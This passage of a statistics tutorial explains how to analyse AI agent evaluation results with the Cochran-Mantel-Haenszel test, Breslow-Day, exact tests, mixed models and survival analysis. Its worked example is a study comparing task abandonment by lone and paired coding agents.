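2. The pooled odds ratio is a weighted average of the strata's odds ratios. Treating the weights as fixed gives its variance as a weighted sum of theirs.
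3. This sum still contains 1/c, which is undefined for Sonnet because c is 0. Assuming that each stratum's odds ratio is close to the pooled one allows the evaluator to rewrite the sum without dividing by any single cell.
4. Swapping the two arms should leave the variance unchanged, but it produces a slightly different formula. The final version is the average of the two.

To write it compactly, let $R_i=a_id_i/N_i$ and $S_i=b_ic_i/N_i$ be stratum i's contributions to the top and bottom of the odds ratio, with totals R and S. Let $P_i=(a_i+d_i)/N_i$ and $Q_i=(b_i+c_i)/N_i$. Then

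$$\operatorname{Var}(\ln \text{OR}_{MH})=\frac{\sum P_iR_i}{2R^2}+\frac{\sum (P_iS_i+Q_iR_i)}{2RS}+\frac{\sum Q_iS_i}{2S^2}$$

and the 95% interval is

$$\text{OR}_{MH}\times e^{\pm1.96\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}}}$$

With one stratum, the variance reduces to the formula in step 1. The variance formula also works for many tiny strata, even matched pairs with one observation per arm, although its derivation assumes large strata.

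The interval requires at least one stratum to add a nonzero term to the denominator, S. On T5, the trading platform task, no pair abandoned any run, so S is zero and T5 on its own has no finite odds ratio or interval.

### The calculation for the ledger task

The published counts for T4 are enough to do the whole calculation by hand.

| | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
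| Solo abandonments (a) | 6 of 33 | 12 of 35 | 9 of 17 | 27 of 85 |
| AgentRoom abandonments (c) | 0 of 17 | 1 of 17 | 2 of 21 | 3 of 55 |
| Expected (E) | 3.96 | 8.75 | 4.92 | 17.63 |
| Variance (V) | 1.21 | 2.19 | 1.98 | 5.38 |
| ad/N | 2.040 | 3.692 | 4.500 | 10.232 |
| bc/N | 0 | 0.442 | 0.421 | 0.863 |

The Solo arm has 9.37 more abandonments than expected. The test statistic is 9.37² / 5.38 = 16.3 (p = 0.00005) without the continuity correction and 8.87² / 5.38 = 14.6 (p = 0.00013) with it. Cho and Lee report p = 0.00005, so they apparently left the correction out.

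That choice makes no practical difference here, and it is also more accurate. The exact hypergeometric probabilities sum to a one-sided p-value of 0.00002, or 0.00004 when doubled.

The common odds ratio is 10.232 / 0.863, or about 11.9. The three terms of the variance of its logarithm are 0.030, 0.257 and 0.211, which add up to 0.498. The standard error is the square root, 0.706, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of 3.0 to 47. These figures match the published ones.

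The interval is wide mainly because pairs abandoned only three runs. If one of the 17 Sonnet pairs had also quit, the odds ratio would have fallen from 11.9 to 7.2. If the one Haiku pair had kept going, the ratio would have risen to about 25. A single run can change the estimate by a factor of about two, but lone agents would have much higher odds of abandonment in either case.

Breslow and Day's rule of thumb is that the chi-square approximation is safe when the expected total is at least five away from both the smallest and the largest possible totals, given how many runs each arm made and how many runs agents abandoned. On T4, the Solo arm could have had anywhere from 0 to 30 of the 30 abandonments, and the expected 17.6 is more than five from both limits.

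A similar rule for confidence limits suggests the upper limit of 47 is only rough. If the true odds ratio were 47, pairs would account for only about one of the 30 abandonments on average, which is too close to zero for a normal approximation to work well. The lower limit of 3.0 doesn't have this problem, and it matters more for deciding whether pairs really abandon less.

### Why the totals give a smaller odds ratio

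The odds ratio from the T4 totals is (27 × 52) / (58 × 3), or 8.1, well below 11.9. Confounding is one of two reasons for the gap.

GPT-5.4 abandoned the task most often in both arms. It accounted for 38% of the AgentRoom runs but 20% of the Solo runs, so the totals make pairs look worse than they should. If each arm had the same mix of models as all 140 runs combined, the Solo rate would be 34% instead of 32% and the AgentRoom rate would be 4.8% instead of 5.5%, for an odds ratio of 10.1. Confounding therefore explains roughly half of the gap, although the share depends on which mix of models the evaluator chooses.

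Most of the rest comes from a property of odds ratios called non-collapsibility: merging strata can change the odds ratio even when there is no confounding at all. Mantel and Haenszel give an extreme example with rates of 1% and 5% in one group and 95% and 99% in another. Applied to agents, with 100 runs in each cell, it looks like this:

| | Lone agents, abandoned | Pairs, abandoned | Odds ratio |
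|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 5 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 5.2 |
| Hard task | 99 of 100 | 95 of 100 | 5.2 |
| Both tasks added up | 104 of 200 | 96 of 200 | 1.17 |

Both arms have the same number of runs on each task, so neither has an unfair advantage. Yet the odds ratio is 5.2 on each task and only 1.17 when the runs from all tasks are added together. The difference in rates is 4 percentage points both on each task and overall.

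This happens because a 4-point increase changes the odds much more near 0% or 100% than near 50%. Going from 1% to 5% multiplies the odds by about five, as does going from 95% to 99%. The merged rates are 48% and 52%, and that increase multiplies the odds by only about 1.2.

Both 5.2 and 1.17 are correct, but 5.2 describes a partner's effect on an agent on a given task, while 1.17 describes the whole set of runs. Mantel and Haenszel thought such extreme cases were rare. In agent evaluations, however, it isn't unusual for a benchmark to contain some tasks that an agent nearly always passes and others that it nearly always fails, so the gap between the two kinds of figure may be larger than in medicine.

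Stratifying also makes the test more sensitive. In the table above, a chi-square test on the totals gives a statistic of 0.64 and a p-value of 0.42, so the arms seem alike. The CMH test gives a statistic of 5.5 and a p-value of 0.02. The excess of abandonments among lone agents is four runs in both tests, but the variance in the chi-square test includes the large difference between the tasks, while the variance in the CMH test excludes it.

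This is a good reason to stratify even when every stratum has equal arms. *FlowPRO* (2026), which presents a method for fine-tuning models that control robots, uses the CMH test in such a design. It compares the method with several baselines on four tasks and two base models, which makes eight strata with 100 runs per arm in each. The expected number of successes in one arm is then half the stratum's successes, and the variance is the stratum's successes times its failures, divided by 796. Equal arms rule out confounding by task or base model, and *FlowPRO* gives greater statistical power as a reason for the test.

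### All 12 strata

Cho and Lee's main odds ratio is 13.7, with a 95% interval from 3.9 to 48 and a chi-square of 22.8. The odds ratio showed no sign of varying between strata (p = 0.92).

In the raw counts, 40 of 131 Solo runs (31%) and 5 of 94 AgentRoom runs (5%) ended in abandonment. The odds ratio from these totals is 7.8, again well below the stratified odds ratio. Cho and Lee also report a Fisher's test on the totals, with a p-value below 0.000001. The CMH result is more reliable because the Fisher's test ignores differences between models and tasks.

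Subtracting the T4 counts leaves 13 abandonments in 46 Solo runs and 2 in 39 AgentRoom runs for the other three tasks. Both AgentRoom abandonments must have been on T1 or T2, the two smaller tasks, because no pair abandoned T5. Cho and Lee show the counts for these nine strata only in a chart, so the 13.7 is harder to check than the 11.9.

The nine extra strata only reduce the standard error of the log odds ratio from 0.71 to about 0.64, so T4 alone provides roughly four-fifths of the full result's precision. Cho and Lee are right that the small strata aren't the main source of the pooled effect, but for that reason "12 strata" makes the evidence sound broader than it is.

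### Strata without abandonments

Some of the small strata have no abandonments in either arm. In such a stratum, a, c and m are all zero, so E, V, ad/N and bc/N are zero too, and the stratum adds nothing to the test, the odds ratio or the interval. Adding a hundred easy tasks that no agent ever abandons would leave the pooled odds ratio and the p-value unchanged. The same is true of a task that every agent abandons in every run.

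A task that no agent abandons in either arm shows that abandonment is rare there, but not how many times higher the odds are in one arm than in the other. Its odds ratio is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

A stratum with abandonments in only one arm still contributes to the pooled result. Sonnet on T4 has no abandonments among its pairs, but it adds 2.04 to the excess of Solo abandonments. Without Sonnet, the common odds ratio on T4 would be 9.5 instead of 11.9.

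Cho and Lee display the strata in a forest plot, a chart with one row for each stratum's odds ratio and interval. A stratum without abandonments has an undefined odds ratio, so they add 0.5 to each of its four cells. For example, if such a stratum has five Solo runs and four AgentRoom runs, its odds ratio becomes (0.5 × 4.5) / (5.5 × 0.5), or 0.82, with an interval from 0.01 to 50.

In the rows that Cho and Lee mark with a dagger, a point estimate near 1 comes entirely from the added halves. A reader could easily mistake it for evidence that the arms are equal, but the huge interval better reflects the uncertainty.

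The added halves are for display only and should stay out of the pooled estimate. Adding a half to every cell on T4 would lower the common odds ratio from 11.9 to 7.3. The raw counts reproduce the published 11.9, so Cho and Lee evidently left the halves out. Breslow and Day warn against a related method that adds a half to each cell and then averages the strata's log odds ratios, because it becomes badly biased when there are many strata with few cases in each.

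### What an odds ratio of 13.7 means

An odds ratio of 13.7 means that the odds of abandoning a task are 13.7 times as high for lone agents as for pairs, not that lone agents abandon tasks 13.7 times as often. The odds are the number of abandoned runs divided by the number of other runs, while the rate, or risk, is the number of abandoned runs divided by all runs. At a rate of 5%, the odds are 5 to 95, or 0.053, so the two measures are nearly equal, but the odds rise to 1 at a rate of 50% and to 9 at a rate of 90%.

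Odds can grow without limit, but a rate can't exceed 100%, so if pairs abandoned 10% of their runs, lone agents couldn't abandon 13.7 times as many, which would be 137%. Mantel and Haenszel note that an odds ratio is close to the ratio of the risks only when the disease is rare. Abandonment by lone agents isn't rare in this experiment. Across all 12 strata, their raw rate was 31%, compared with 5% for pairs, a difference of a factor of 5.7.

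The choice of outcome also affects how large the difference seems. Lone agents didn't abandon 69% of their runs and pairs didn't abandon 95%, which makes pairs 1.4 times as good on that measure. The raw odds ratio is 7.8 whether the evaluator counts the runs that were abandoned or the runs that weren't.

What a common odds ratio of 13.7 implies for a developer depends on how often her agent quits when it works alone on a given task:

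| Lone agent's abandonment rate | Implied rate for a pair | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4% | 13 |
| 30% | 3.0% | 9.9 |
| 70% | 15% | 4.8 |
| 90% | 40% | 2.3 |

If lone agents abandon 30% of their runs, the published interval of 3.9 to 48 is consistent with pairs abandoning about 1% to 10% of theirs. At 10%, lone agents would abandon the task about three times as often as pairs.

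## When does a pooled result mislead, and which methods can replace it?

AgentRoom pools 12 combinations of model and task into one odds ratio of 13.7, which describes them well only if a partner has a similar effect in each. The ratio's p-value and confidence interval also depend on having enough abandoned runs and on the runs being independent. Even if these conditions hold, the result applies only to those 12 combinations.

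### Different effects in different strata

The Breslow-Day test checks whether one odds ratio fits every stratum. For each stratum, the evaluator works out how many abandonments the Solo arm would have if its odds ratio equalled the pooled one. With $n_1$ Solo runs, $n_2$ AgentRoom runs and $m$ abandonments in total, this fitted number $A$ solves

$$\frac{A\,(n_2-m+A)}{(m-A)(n_1-A)}=\text{OR}_{MH}$$

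The test then squares the gap between the observed number $a$ and the fitted one, divides by the variance, and adds up the results:

$$X^2_{BD}=\sum_i\frac{(a_i-A_i)^2}{V_i},\qquad \frac{1}{V_i}=\frac{1}{A_i}+\frac{1}{m_i-A_i}+\frac{1}{n_{1i}-A_i}+\frac{1}{n_{2i}-m_i+A_i}$$

If the true odds ratios are equal, the Breslow-Day statistic roughly follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than there are strata. The match is inexact because the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio leaves a small gap between the observed total, $\sum a_i$, and the fitted total, $\sum A_i$. Tarone's correction adjusts for this gap by subtracting $(\sum a_i-\sum A_i)^2/\sum V_i$ from the statistic. Software may apply the correction only if the user asks for it, as with the DescTools R function documented in *Breslow-Day Test for Homogeneity of the Odds Ratios*.

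On the ledger task, T4, with a pooled odds ratio of 11.9, the calculation looks like this:

| | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed Solo abandonments | 6 | 12 | 9 |
| Fitted Solo abandonments | 5.71 | 12.26 | 9.13 |
| Variance | 0.27 | 0.65 | 1.22 |
| Contribution to the statistic | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The statistic is 0.44, or 0.43 after Tarone's correction, and the p-value is 0.81. Cho and Lee report 0.92 for all 12 strata and conclude that the effects are "statistically indistinguishable". That is true, but with so few abandonments, even very different effects would be indistinguishable.

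If two of the six Sonnet abandonments had happened in the AgentRoom arm, lone agents would have abandoned 4 of 33 runs and pairs 2 of 17, or 12% each. A partner would have made no difference with Sonnet, while the odds ratios for Haiku and GPT-5.4 would have stayed at 8.3 and 10.7. The corrected test would still give a p-value of 0.12.

An interval is more informative than the test. GPT-5.4's odds ratio on T4 is 1.3 times Haiku's, but the 95% interval for that comparison runs from about 0.08 times to 20 times.

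The test is also unreliable with this little data. SAS's *The FREQ Procedure*, the manual for a widely used statistics program, advises that every stratum should be fairly large and that at least 80% of the expected cell counts should exceed five. The 12 strata have 48 cells, so at least 39 would need expected counts above five. Only nine of the 12 cells on T4 meet that threshold, so 30 of the other 36 would have to meet it too. That would require more than 150 runs, and those 36 cells have only 85 between them.

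Strata without abandonments provide no evidence about whether the odds ratio varies between strata, so they shouldn't count towards the test's degrees of freedom. With 11 degrees of freedom, a p-value of 0.92 corresponds to a test statistic of about 5.2. If four strata had no abandonments, the same statistic with seven degrees of freedom would give a p-value of about 0.64. Neither p-value suggests that the effects differ.

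The Breslow-Day test often misses real differences when samples are small. Bagheri, Ayatollahi and Jafari (2011), in *Comparison of three tests of homogeneity of odds ratios in multicenter trials*, simulated clinical trials in which the true odds ratio varied between centres. With four centres of 40 patients each, the test detected the variation in only 22 to 56% of trials, depending on how large the variation was. With eight centres of 200 patients, it did so in at least 92%. When one of the four centres had 100 of the 160 patients, the detection rate fell to between 17 and 43%. AgentRoom is similarly lopsided, with 140 of its 225 runs on one task.

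Replacing Breslow-Day with another test is unlikely to help much. It had the highest power of the three tests that Bagheri and colleagues compared, and it was often the best of the earlier tests in the simulations in *An accurate test for homogeneity of odds ratios based on Cochran’s Q-statistic*.

Zelen's exact test doesn't rely on the chi-square approximation, but it is still limited by sparse data. It lists every way of dividing the pairs' abandonments among the strata, and the p-value is the sum of the probabilities of those no more likely than the actual division. On T4 the pairs have three abandonments, which can be divided among the models in ten ways. The actual division (none for Sonnet, one for Haiku and two for GPT-5.4) is the most likely of the ten, so the p-value is 1. The data fit a common odds ratio as well as they could, but this result is based on only three abandoned runs.

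### Effects in opposite directions

The CMH test remains valid if the true effects differ only in size. Effects in opposite directions are more dangerous, as in this invented example:

| | Lone agents, abandoned | Pairs, abandoned | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 2.7 |
| Model B | 10 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 0.375 |

Lone agents have five more abandonments than expected with Model A and five fewer with Model B. The CMH statistic is therefore exactly 0 and the common odds ratio is 1, although the difference is significant within each model (p = 0.03). The Breslow-Day test detects that the odds ratios differ between the models (p = 0.002). According to SAS, a non-significant CMH result can mean either that there is no effect or that no single pattern is strong enough to dominate.

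Agents sometimes respond to the same change in opposite ways. On T5, the trading platform task, Cho and Lee found that with a partner, Haiku's average quality score rose from 0.42 to 0.71, while GPT-5.4's fell from 0.67 to 0.53. These averages come from seven to nine runs each, and the syntax-tree scorer penalizes GPT-5.4's single-file style, so the reversal could be due to chance or scoring. But it's a good reason to report every stratum's results next to the pooled result.

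A pooled effect can also hide which models produce it. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) sent 3,600 agents running six models to a simulated online grocery. On average, more reasoning made the agents less likely to accept preselected products and more likely to follow cues about what other shoppers chose. The drop in accepting preselected products came mainly from flagship models, while the increase in following other shoppers came mainly from smaller ones. A developer who uses only one of these models needs the result for that model.

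### Too few abandonments

The Mantel-Fleiss criterion gives the rule of thumb about expected totals a precise form. For each stratum, the evaluator finds the smallest and largest possible number of Solo abandonments given the table's totals:

$$L=\max(0,\;m-n_2),\qquad U=\min(m,\;n_1)$$

The criterion is that the smaller of $\sum E-\sum L$ and $\sum U-\sum E$ should be at least 5, where E is the expected number if the arm makes no difference. The smaller value is 12.4 on T4 but only 1 for the small Gemini trial.

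If the two arms are the same size, each should have half the abandonments, so the criterion generally requires about ten abandoned runs in total. These runs can be spread over many small strata, because the CMH test only needs the total sample to be large.

If the criterion is below 5, the evaluator can use the exact conditional test. It works in three steps:

1. For each stratum, count the ways to get each possible number of Solo abandonments, keeping the table's totals fixed.
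2. Combine the strata to get the number of ways to reach each possible overall total.
3. Find the share of all these ways in which the total is at least as high as the actual one. This is the one-sided p-value.

Weighting each outcome by an assumed odds ratio raised to the power of the Solo total also gives an exact interval. On T4, this interval runs from 2.8 to 63 and the approximate one from 3.0 to 47, so only the upper limit depends much on the method. According to SAS, exact limits are conservative because counts change in whole steps.

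### Runs that share a day or a machine

No exact method can correct for dependence between runs. Runs made on the same afternoon share a version of the hosted model, a level of server load and perhaps a machine. A single problem that afternoon may cause several agents to quit, and the test counts each one as independent evidence.

If an evaluator makes her runs in batches of ten, each from a single arm, and a share ρ of the variance in abandonment lies between batches, the variance of her comparison grows by a factor of roughly 1 + 9ρ. With a ρ of 0.1, the test statistic on T4 falls from 16.3 to about 8.6 and the p-value rises from 0.00005 to 0.003. The result would become non-significant at a ρ of about 0.36. That seems high for ordinary variation between afternoons, but an outage or a bad update could cause it.

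A better run order prevents most of this:

- Divide the runs for each model and task into small blocks, such as two Solo and two AgentRoom runs.
- Randomise the order within each block, and finish one block before starting the next.
- Give both arms the same machines.
- Record the block, start time, machine and model version of every run.

The evaluator can then use each block as a separate stratum. This removes any difference between blocks, just as stratifying by task removes differences in difficulty. A block with runs from only one arm drops out of the comparison, so crashed runs are worth replacing.

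Cho and Lee pinned the versions of the programs that ran the agents (2.1.119 for Claude Code and 0.120.0 for Codex) and logged each run's model identifier. They set no random seeds. They don't report the order of the runs, so their argument that changes in the hosted models would "move both arms together" is hard to check.

Using the same program version and time limit in both arms doesn't guarantee that a change affects them equally. Cho and Lee's coordination server at first used a message format that crashed Gemini's program. Only the AgentRoom arm uses that server, so the fault and its repair affected only that arm. They handled this properly by making fresh Gemini runs in both arms after the repair.

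The evaluator should also decide in advance when to stop adding runs. If she tests at five evenly spaced points and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05, she will find a difference about 14% of the time when none exists, rather than 5%. To keep the rate at 5%, she can fix the number of runs and test once at the end, or plan the five tests and require p below about 0.016 at each.

Cho and Lee don't give a stopping rule. Their T4 cells have between 17 and 35 runs, and the abandonment pool includes some runs that finished after they had fixed the quality comparison. Repeated testing is unlikely to explain a p-value of 0.00005, but it could matter for borderline results, such as 0.027 for Sonnet's average quality.

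### From these tasks to new ones

The CMH test treats the strata as fixed, so it tests whether a partner makes a difference for these models on these tasks. More runs make the result more precise only for those models and tasks. A developer with a different task needs to know how much the effect varies between tasks.

AgentRoom has four tasks, all using the same TypeScript starting template, and abandonment was lower for pairs on all four. If a partner had no effect and each task were equally likely to favour either side, all four would favour pairs one time in 16 (p = 0.06 one-sided, 0.125 two-sided). Agreement across four tasks is therefore inconclusive when the task is the unit of evidence. Six tasks that all favoured pairs would reach the 5% level in a two-sided test.

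Cho and Lee's small checks in other languages suggest that early abandonment may not carry over. They ran Haiku once alone and once as a pair on each of ten Python projects. The lone agents failed three projects but worked for about the full ten minutes on each, so none of these failures was an early exit. On the TypeScript ledger, lone Haiku agents abandoned 34% of their runs. Zero early exits in ten runs is still consistent with a true rate of up to 31%, so this is weak evidence at most.

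Lone GPT-5.4 agents abandoned 9 of 17 runs (53%) of the ledger task in TypeScript. For the other check, Cho and Lee moved the task to Rust and allowed 700 seconds instead of 600. Five lone agents then scored 0.71 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Those figures mean that no run scored below about 0.5, so probably none of the agents left a stub. If the true abandonment rate were still 53%, five runs without an abandonment would happen only about 2% of the time. When lone agents rarely abandon a task, adding a partner can prevent few abandonments, whatever the odds ratio.

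### A difference in percentage points

Developers often want to know how many abandoned runs a partner would prevent. The Mantel-Haenszel risk difference answers this by averaging the differences in rates, with the same weights as the CMH test:

$$\text{RD}_{MH}=\frac{\sum w_i\left(\frac{a_i}{n_{1i}}-\frac{c_i}{n_{2i}}\right)}{\sum w_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{n_{1i}n_{2i}}{N_i}$$

Here c is the number of AgentRoom abandonments and N is the number of runs in both arms combined. On T4, the abandonment rates in the two arms differ by 18 percentage points for Sonnet, 28 for Haiku and 43 for GPT-5.4. The weighted average difference is 9.37 / 32.06, or about 29 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 18 to 41. Pairing therefore prevents about one abandonment in every three or four runs.

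The risk difference also includes tasks with no abandonments, which don't affect the odds ratio. Adding an easy task with 20 runs per arm and no abandonments would lower the risk difference from 29 to 22 points and leave the odds ratio at 11.9. The risk difference is therefore a fair summary of this set of tasks, but a poor estimate of the difference for another mix of tasks.

It also gives a usable answer on T5, where the odds ratio is infinite because no pair abandoned any run.

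### Shuffling the labels

The permutation test for comparing the spread of two arms can also be stratified. The evaluator shuffles the labels "Solo" and "AgentRoom" only among runs in the same stratum, so differences between models and tasks can't distort the comparison.

For abandonment counts, this is equivalent to the exact conditional test, but it also works for other measures, such as average quality. If the evaluator randomised the run order within blocks, shuffling within those blocks reproduces the randomisation she used.

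A permutation test has to shuffle whole units when the results within a unit may be related. In Halimeh and colleagues' study, 3,600 agents each chose six products, making 21,600 choices in total. An agent that follows one cue may well follow the next, so a test that shuffles all the choices separately could overstate the evidence. Keeping each agent's six choices together avoids this.

For matched runs, the equivalent is to flip the sign of each difference at random. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), which compares software interfaces designed for agents with ordinary ones, matches runs by task, fault and model and uses 10,000 such flips. It resamples whole tasks to get its intervals. A secondary analysis of whether the effect depends on the model has only eight tasks, and the paper does not treat it as confirmatory. This is sensible, because flipping eight whole tasks gives only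 256 patterns, so a two-sided p-value can't go below 0.008. With AgentRoom's four tasks, it couldn't go below 0.125.

### Adjusting for other differences between runs

Stratifying works for categories such as model and task, but becomes awkward for measurements such as server load or time of day. Logistic regression can include both. It models the logarithm of the odds of abandonment as

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha_i+\beta x+\gamma z$$

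where $\alpha_i$ is the difficulty of stratum i, x is 1 for a lone agent and 0 for a pair, and z is the measurement. The odds ratio between the arms, adjusted for z, is $e^\beta$.

Ordinary logistic regression estimates a separate $\alpha_i$ for each stratum, which biases the estimated odds ratio when there are many small strata. With one run per arm in each stratum, the estimate approaches the square of the true odds ratio, so a true value of 3 would come out near 9. Conditional logistic regression avoids this bias by fixing the number of abandonments in each stratum, which removes $\alpha_i$ from the calculation. If the arm is the only variable, the score test from conditional logistic regression is the CMH test.

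The method can't make up for having too few events, and three abandonments among pairs on T4 are hardly enough to support even one extra variable. The evaluator also shouldn't adjust for anything the arm affects, such as the number of files or messages, because that could remove part of the effect she wants to measure.

### Treating tasks as a sample

A mixed-effects model asks how much the effect varies between tasks, and therefore what to expect from a new one. In place of a separate number for every task, it assumes that tasks come from a larger population:

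$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha+u_t+(\beta+b_t)\,x$$

$u_t$ is how much harder task t is than average, and $b_t$ is how much the effect on that task differs from the average effect β. The model estimates the standard deviations of both. A Bayesian hierarchical model has the same structure but starts from a stated range of plausible values for each quantity.

How well a result generalizes to new tasks depends on τ, the standard deviation of $b_t$. If the average odds ratio were exactly 11.9 and τ were 1, about 95% of new tasks would have an odds ratio between 1.7 and 85. If τ were 2, the range would be 0.2 to 600, and a partner would make abandonment more likely on roughly one task in nine.

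Four tasks are too few to tell these cases apart. Bagheri and colleagues recommend the mixed model for about eight or more centres, and found its test for varying effects too cautious with four. The Bayesian version still gives an answer with four tasks, but the answer depends heavily on the starting range for τ, so the evaluator should show the results for several ranges.

Five tasks may also be too few to show whether a hierarchical model fits better than one that treats the tasks as unrelated. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial of laboratory tasks such as cell culture and molecular cloning, compared the two models and found that they fitted almost equally well, with scores of −362.7 and −364.9 and an uncertainty of about 16 on each. When the fits are this close, it's best to report both versions and see whether the conclusion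 changes.

### One run per arm on each task

Many benchmarks have dozens of tasks and only one run of each agent per task. McNemar's test suits this design. It ignores tasks where both agents had the same outcome and asks which agent did better on the rest. If agent 1 alone succeeded on b tasks and agent 2 alone on c, the statistic is

$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

This is the CMH test with every task as its own stratum of two runs, and the common odds ratio is b/c. The exact version, used when there are few disagreements, treats each one as a fair coin flip. It can reach the 5% level with as few as five disagreements in a one-sided test, or six in a two-sided test, if all of them go in the same direction.

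On AgentRoom's ten Python projects, pairs of agents passed eight and single agents passed seven. The outcomes differed on only one project, so the two-sided p-value is 1. Cho and Lee rightly treat the result as descriptive.

*Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026) uses the one-sided exact test to compare its own agent with others on 35 tasks. The outcome is whether the agent ended by claiming success, but success is defined more strictly for the paper's own agent, which also had to pass a check by a language model. The others only had to exit without an error and report success. This difference counts against the paper's own agent, so any lead it has is more convincing. Reaching the limit of 120 cycles, $2 or five hours counts as failure, which is necessary if every task needs a yes-or-no outcome.

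A significant McNemar result shows that one agent did better than the other on these tasks by more than luck in single runs would explain. It doesn't measure how often either agent's result on a task would change on a second attempt. With five runs per agent, pairing run 3 of one agent with run 3 of the other adds nothing unless those runs were in the same block.

### Time to abandonment

A yes-or-no label also leaves out when the agent quit, which survival analysis takes into account. Medical researchers developed it for studies that end while some patients are still alive. Those patients are "censored", meaning that their time of death is unknown but later than the end of the study. A run that reaches a ten-minute time limit is censored in the same way, because the agent hadn't quit by then but might have quit later.

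Survival analysis would solve one problem with AgentRoom's label, which mixes runs that ended early with runs that used their full budget. It would count an early ending as abandonment if the logs show that the agent itself ended the run, and it would treat full-budget runs as censored.

The log-rank test compares two arms over time. Each time an agent quits, the evaluator makes a two-by-two table of the runs still going and works out the chance that the quitter came from the Solo arm. She then adds up the tables as in the CMH test, so the log-rank test is CMH with moments in time as the strata. Suppose lone agents quit after 1, 2 and 4 minutes and one pair quits after 6, out of five runs per arm, and all other runs reach the limit:

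| Minute | Solo runs still going | Paired runs still going | Expected Solo quits | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 2 | 5 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Total | | | 1.61 | 0.94 |

Lone agents quit three times against an expected 1.61, which gives a statistic of 1.39² / 0.94, or 2.1 (p = 0.15). If the evaluator ignores the times and only compares three abandonments in five runs with one in five, the statistic is 1.5 (p = 0.22). Four abandonments are too few to show whether the groups differ, but timing adds a little information. With several models and tasks, the evaluator makes separate tables for each combination of model and task.

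An agent that has finished its task can no longer abandon it, so the log-rank test can treat finished runs as censored. The test then compares how readily agents quit while they are still working. But censoring finished runs in a Kaplan-Meier curve, the usual graph of the share still going, would exaggerate abandonment. If half the agents finish by minute five and half of the others then quit, the curve implies that 50% abandon the task, when only 25% do. Plotting the share of all runs abandoned by each minute avoids this.

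Censoring must also be unrelated to how close the agent was to quitting. A fixed time limit meets this condition, but a monitoring program that stops hopeless-looking runs doesn't, because the agent may have been about to abandon those runs.

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, applied survival analysis to 84,540 runs with eight models. They copied the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, the agent chose to wait or to take the smaller reward, which ended the run. They treated runs in which the agent waited to the end as censored.

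To measure what made agents give in, they used a discrete-time hazard model. The hazard is the chance of taking the reward at a given step for an agent that has waited until then:

$$\ln\frac{h(t)}{1-h(t)}=\alpha_t+\beta x$$

This is logistic regression with one row for every step of every run. $\alpha_t$ is the baseline for step t, and x stands for the experimental conditions and the model. Telling the agent to act as a child rather than an adult multiplied its odds of giving in at each step by 8.65. Requiring it to question itself first multiplied them by 1.10. Letting agents see what others did made no measurable difference to how often they gave in.

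A final success rate would not show when agents quit. About 6% took the reward at the first opportunity, and few did so immediately afterwards. Bogdanov and colleagues found three patterns across models. Some had a low, nearly constant risk of quitting, some quit mostly at the start, and some had a second peak near the end. A scaffold that reminds the agent to continue might help late in the run but do nothing for a model that quits at once. Using one odds ratio per condition again assumes that the condition has the same effect on all models at all steps, which these patterns give reason to doubt.

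Some of the summary figures don't fit together. Bogdanov and colleagues report that 17.6% of agents gave in, but 14,025 of 84,540 is 16.6%, so the higher figure may be an average over conditions. They also report that agents typically gave in after about 17 steps, if they did at all, and that the average wait across all agents was 16.5 steps. The 82.4% that never gave in would alone contribute 16.5 steps to that average (0.824 × 20), or 15.7 if the full wait counts as 19. Either way, the other agents must have given in early on average, which conflicts with the reported 17 steps.

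Taking a permitted reward early also differs from leaving a job undone, and the models tested, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, are several generations old. The study is more useful as an example of the method than as evidence of how often current agents quit.

### Choosing a method

| Study design | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| Repeated runs of both arms on each model and task, with at least ten or so abandonments | CMH test, with the common odds ratio and the risk difference |
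| The same design with fewer abandonments | Exact conditional test and interval |
| Effects that seem to point in opposite directions | Separate results for each stratum, with an interval for the difference between them |
| Runs spread over several days or machines | CMH or permutation test with each block as a stratum |
| Quality scores instead of yes-or-no outcomes | Stratified permutation test |
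| Measurements such as server load that differ between runs | Conditional logistic regression |
| One run per arm on each of many tasks | McNemar's exact test |
| At least eight tasks, and a claim about new ones | Mixed-effects or Bayesian hierarchical model |
| Known stopping times, with some runs cut off by the limit | Log-rank test stratified by model and task, or a discrete-time hazard model |
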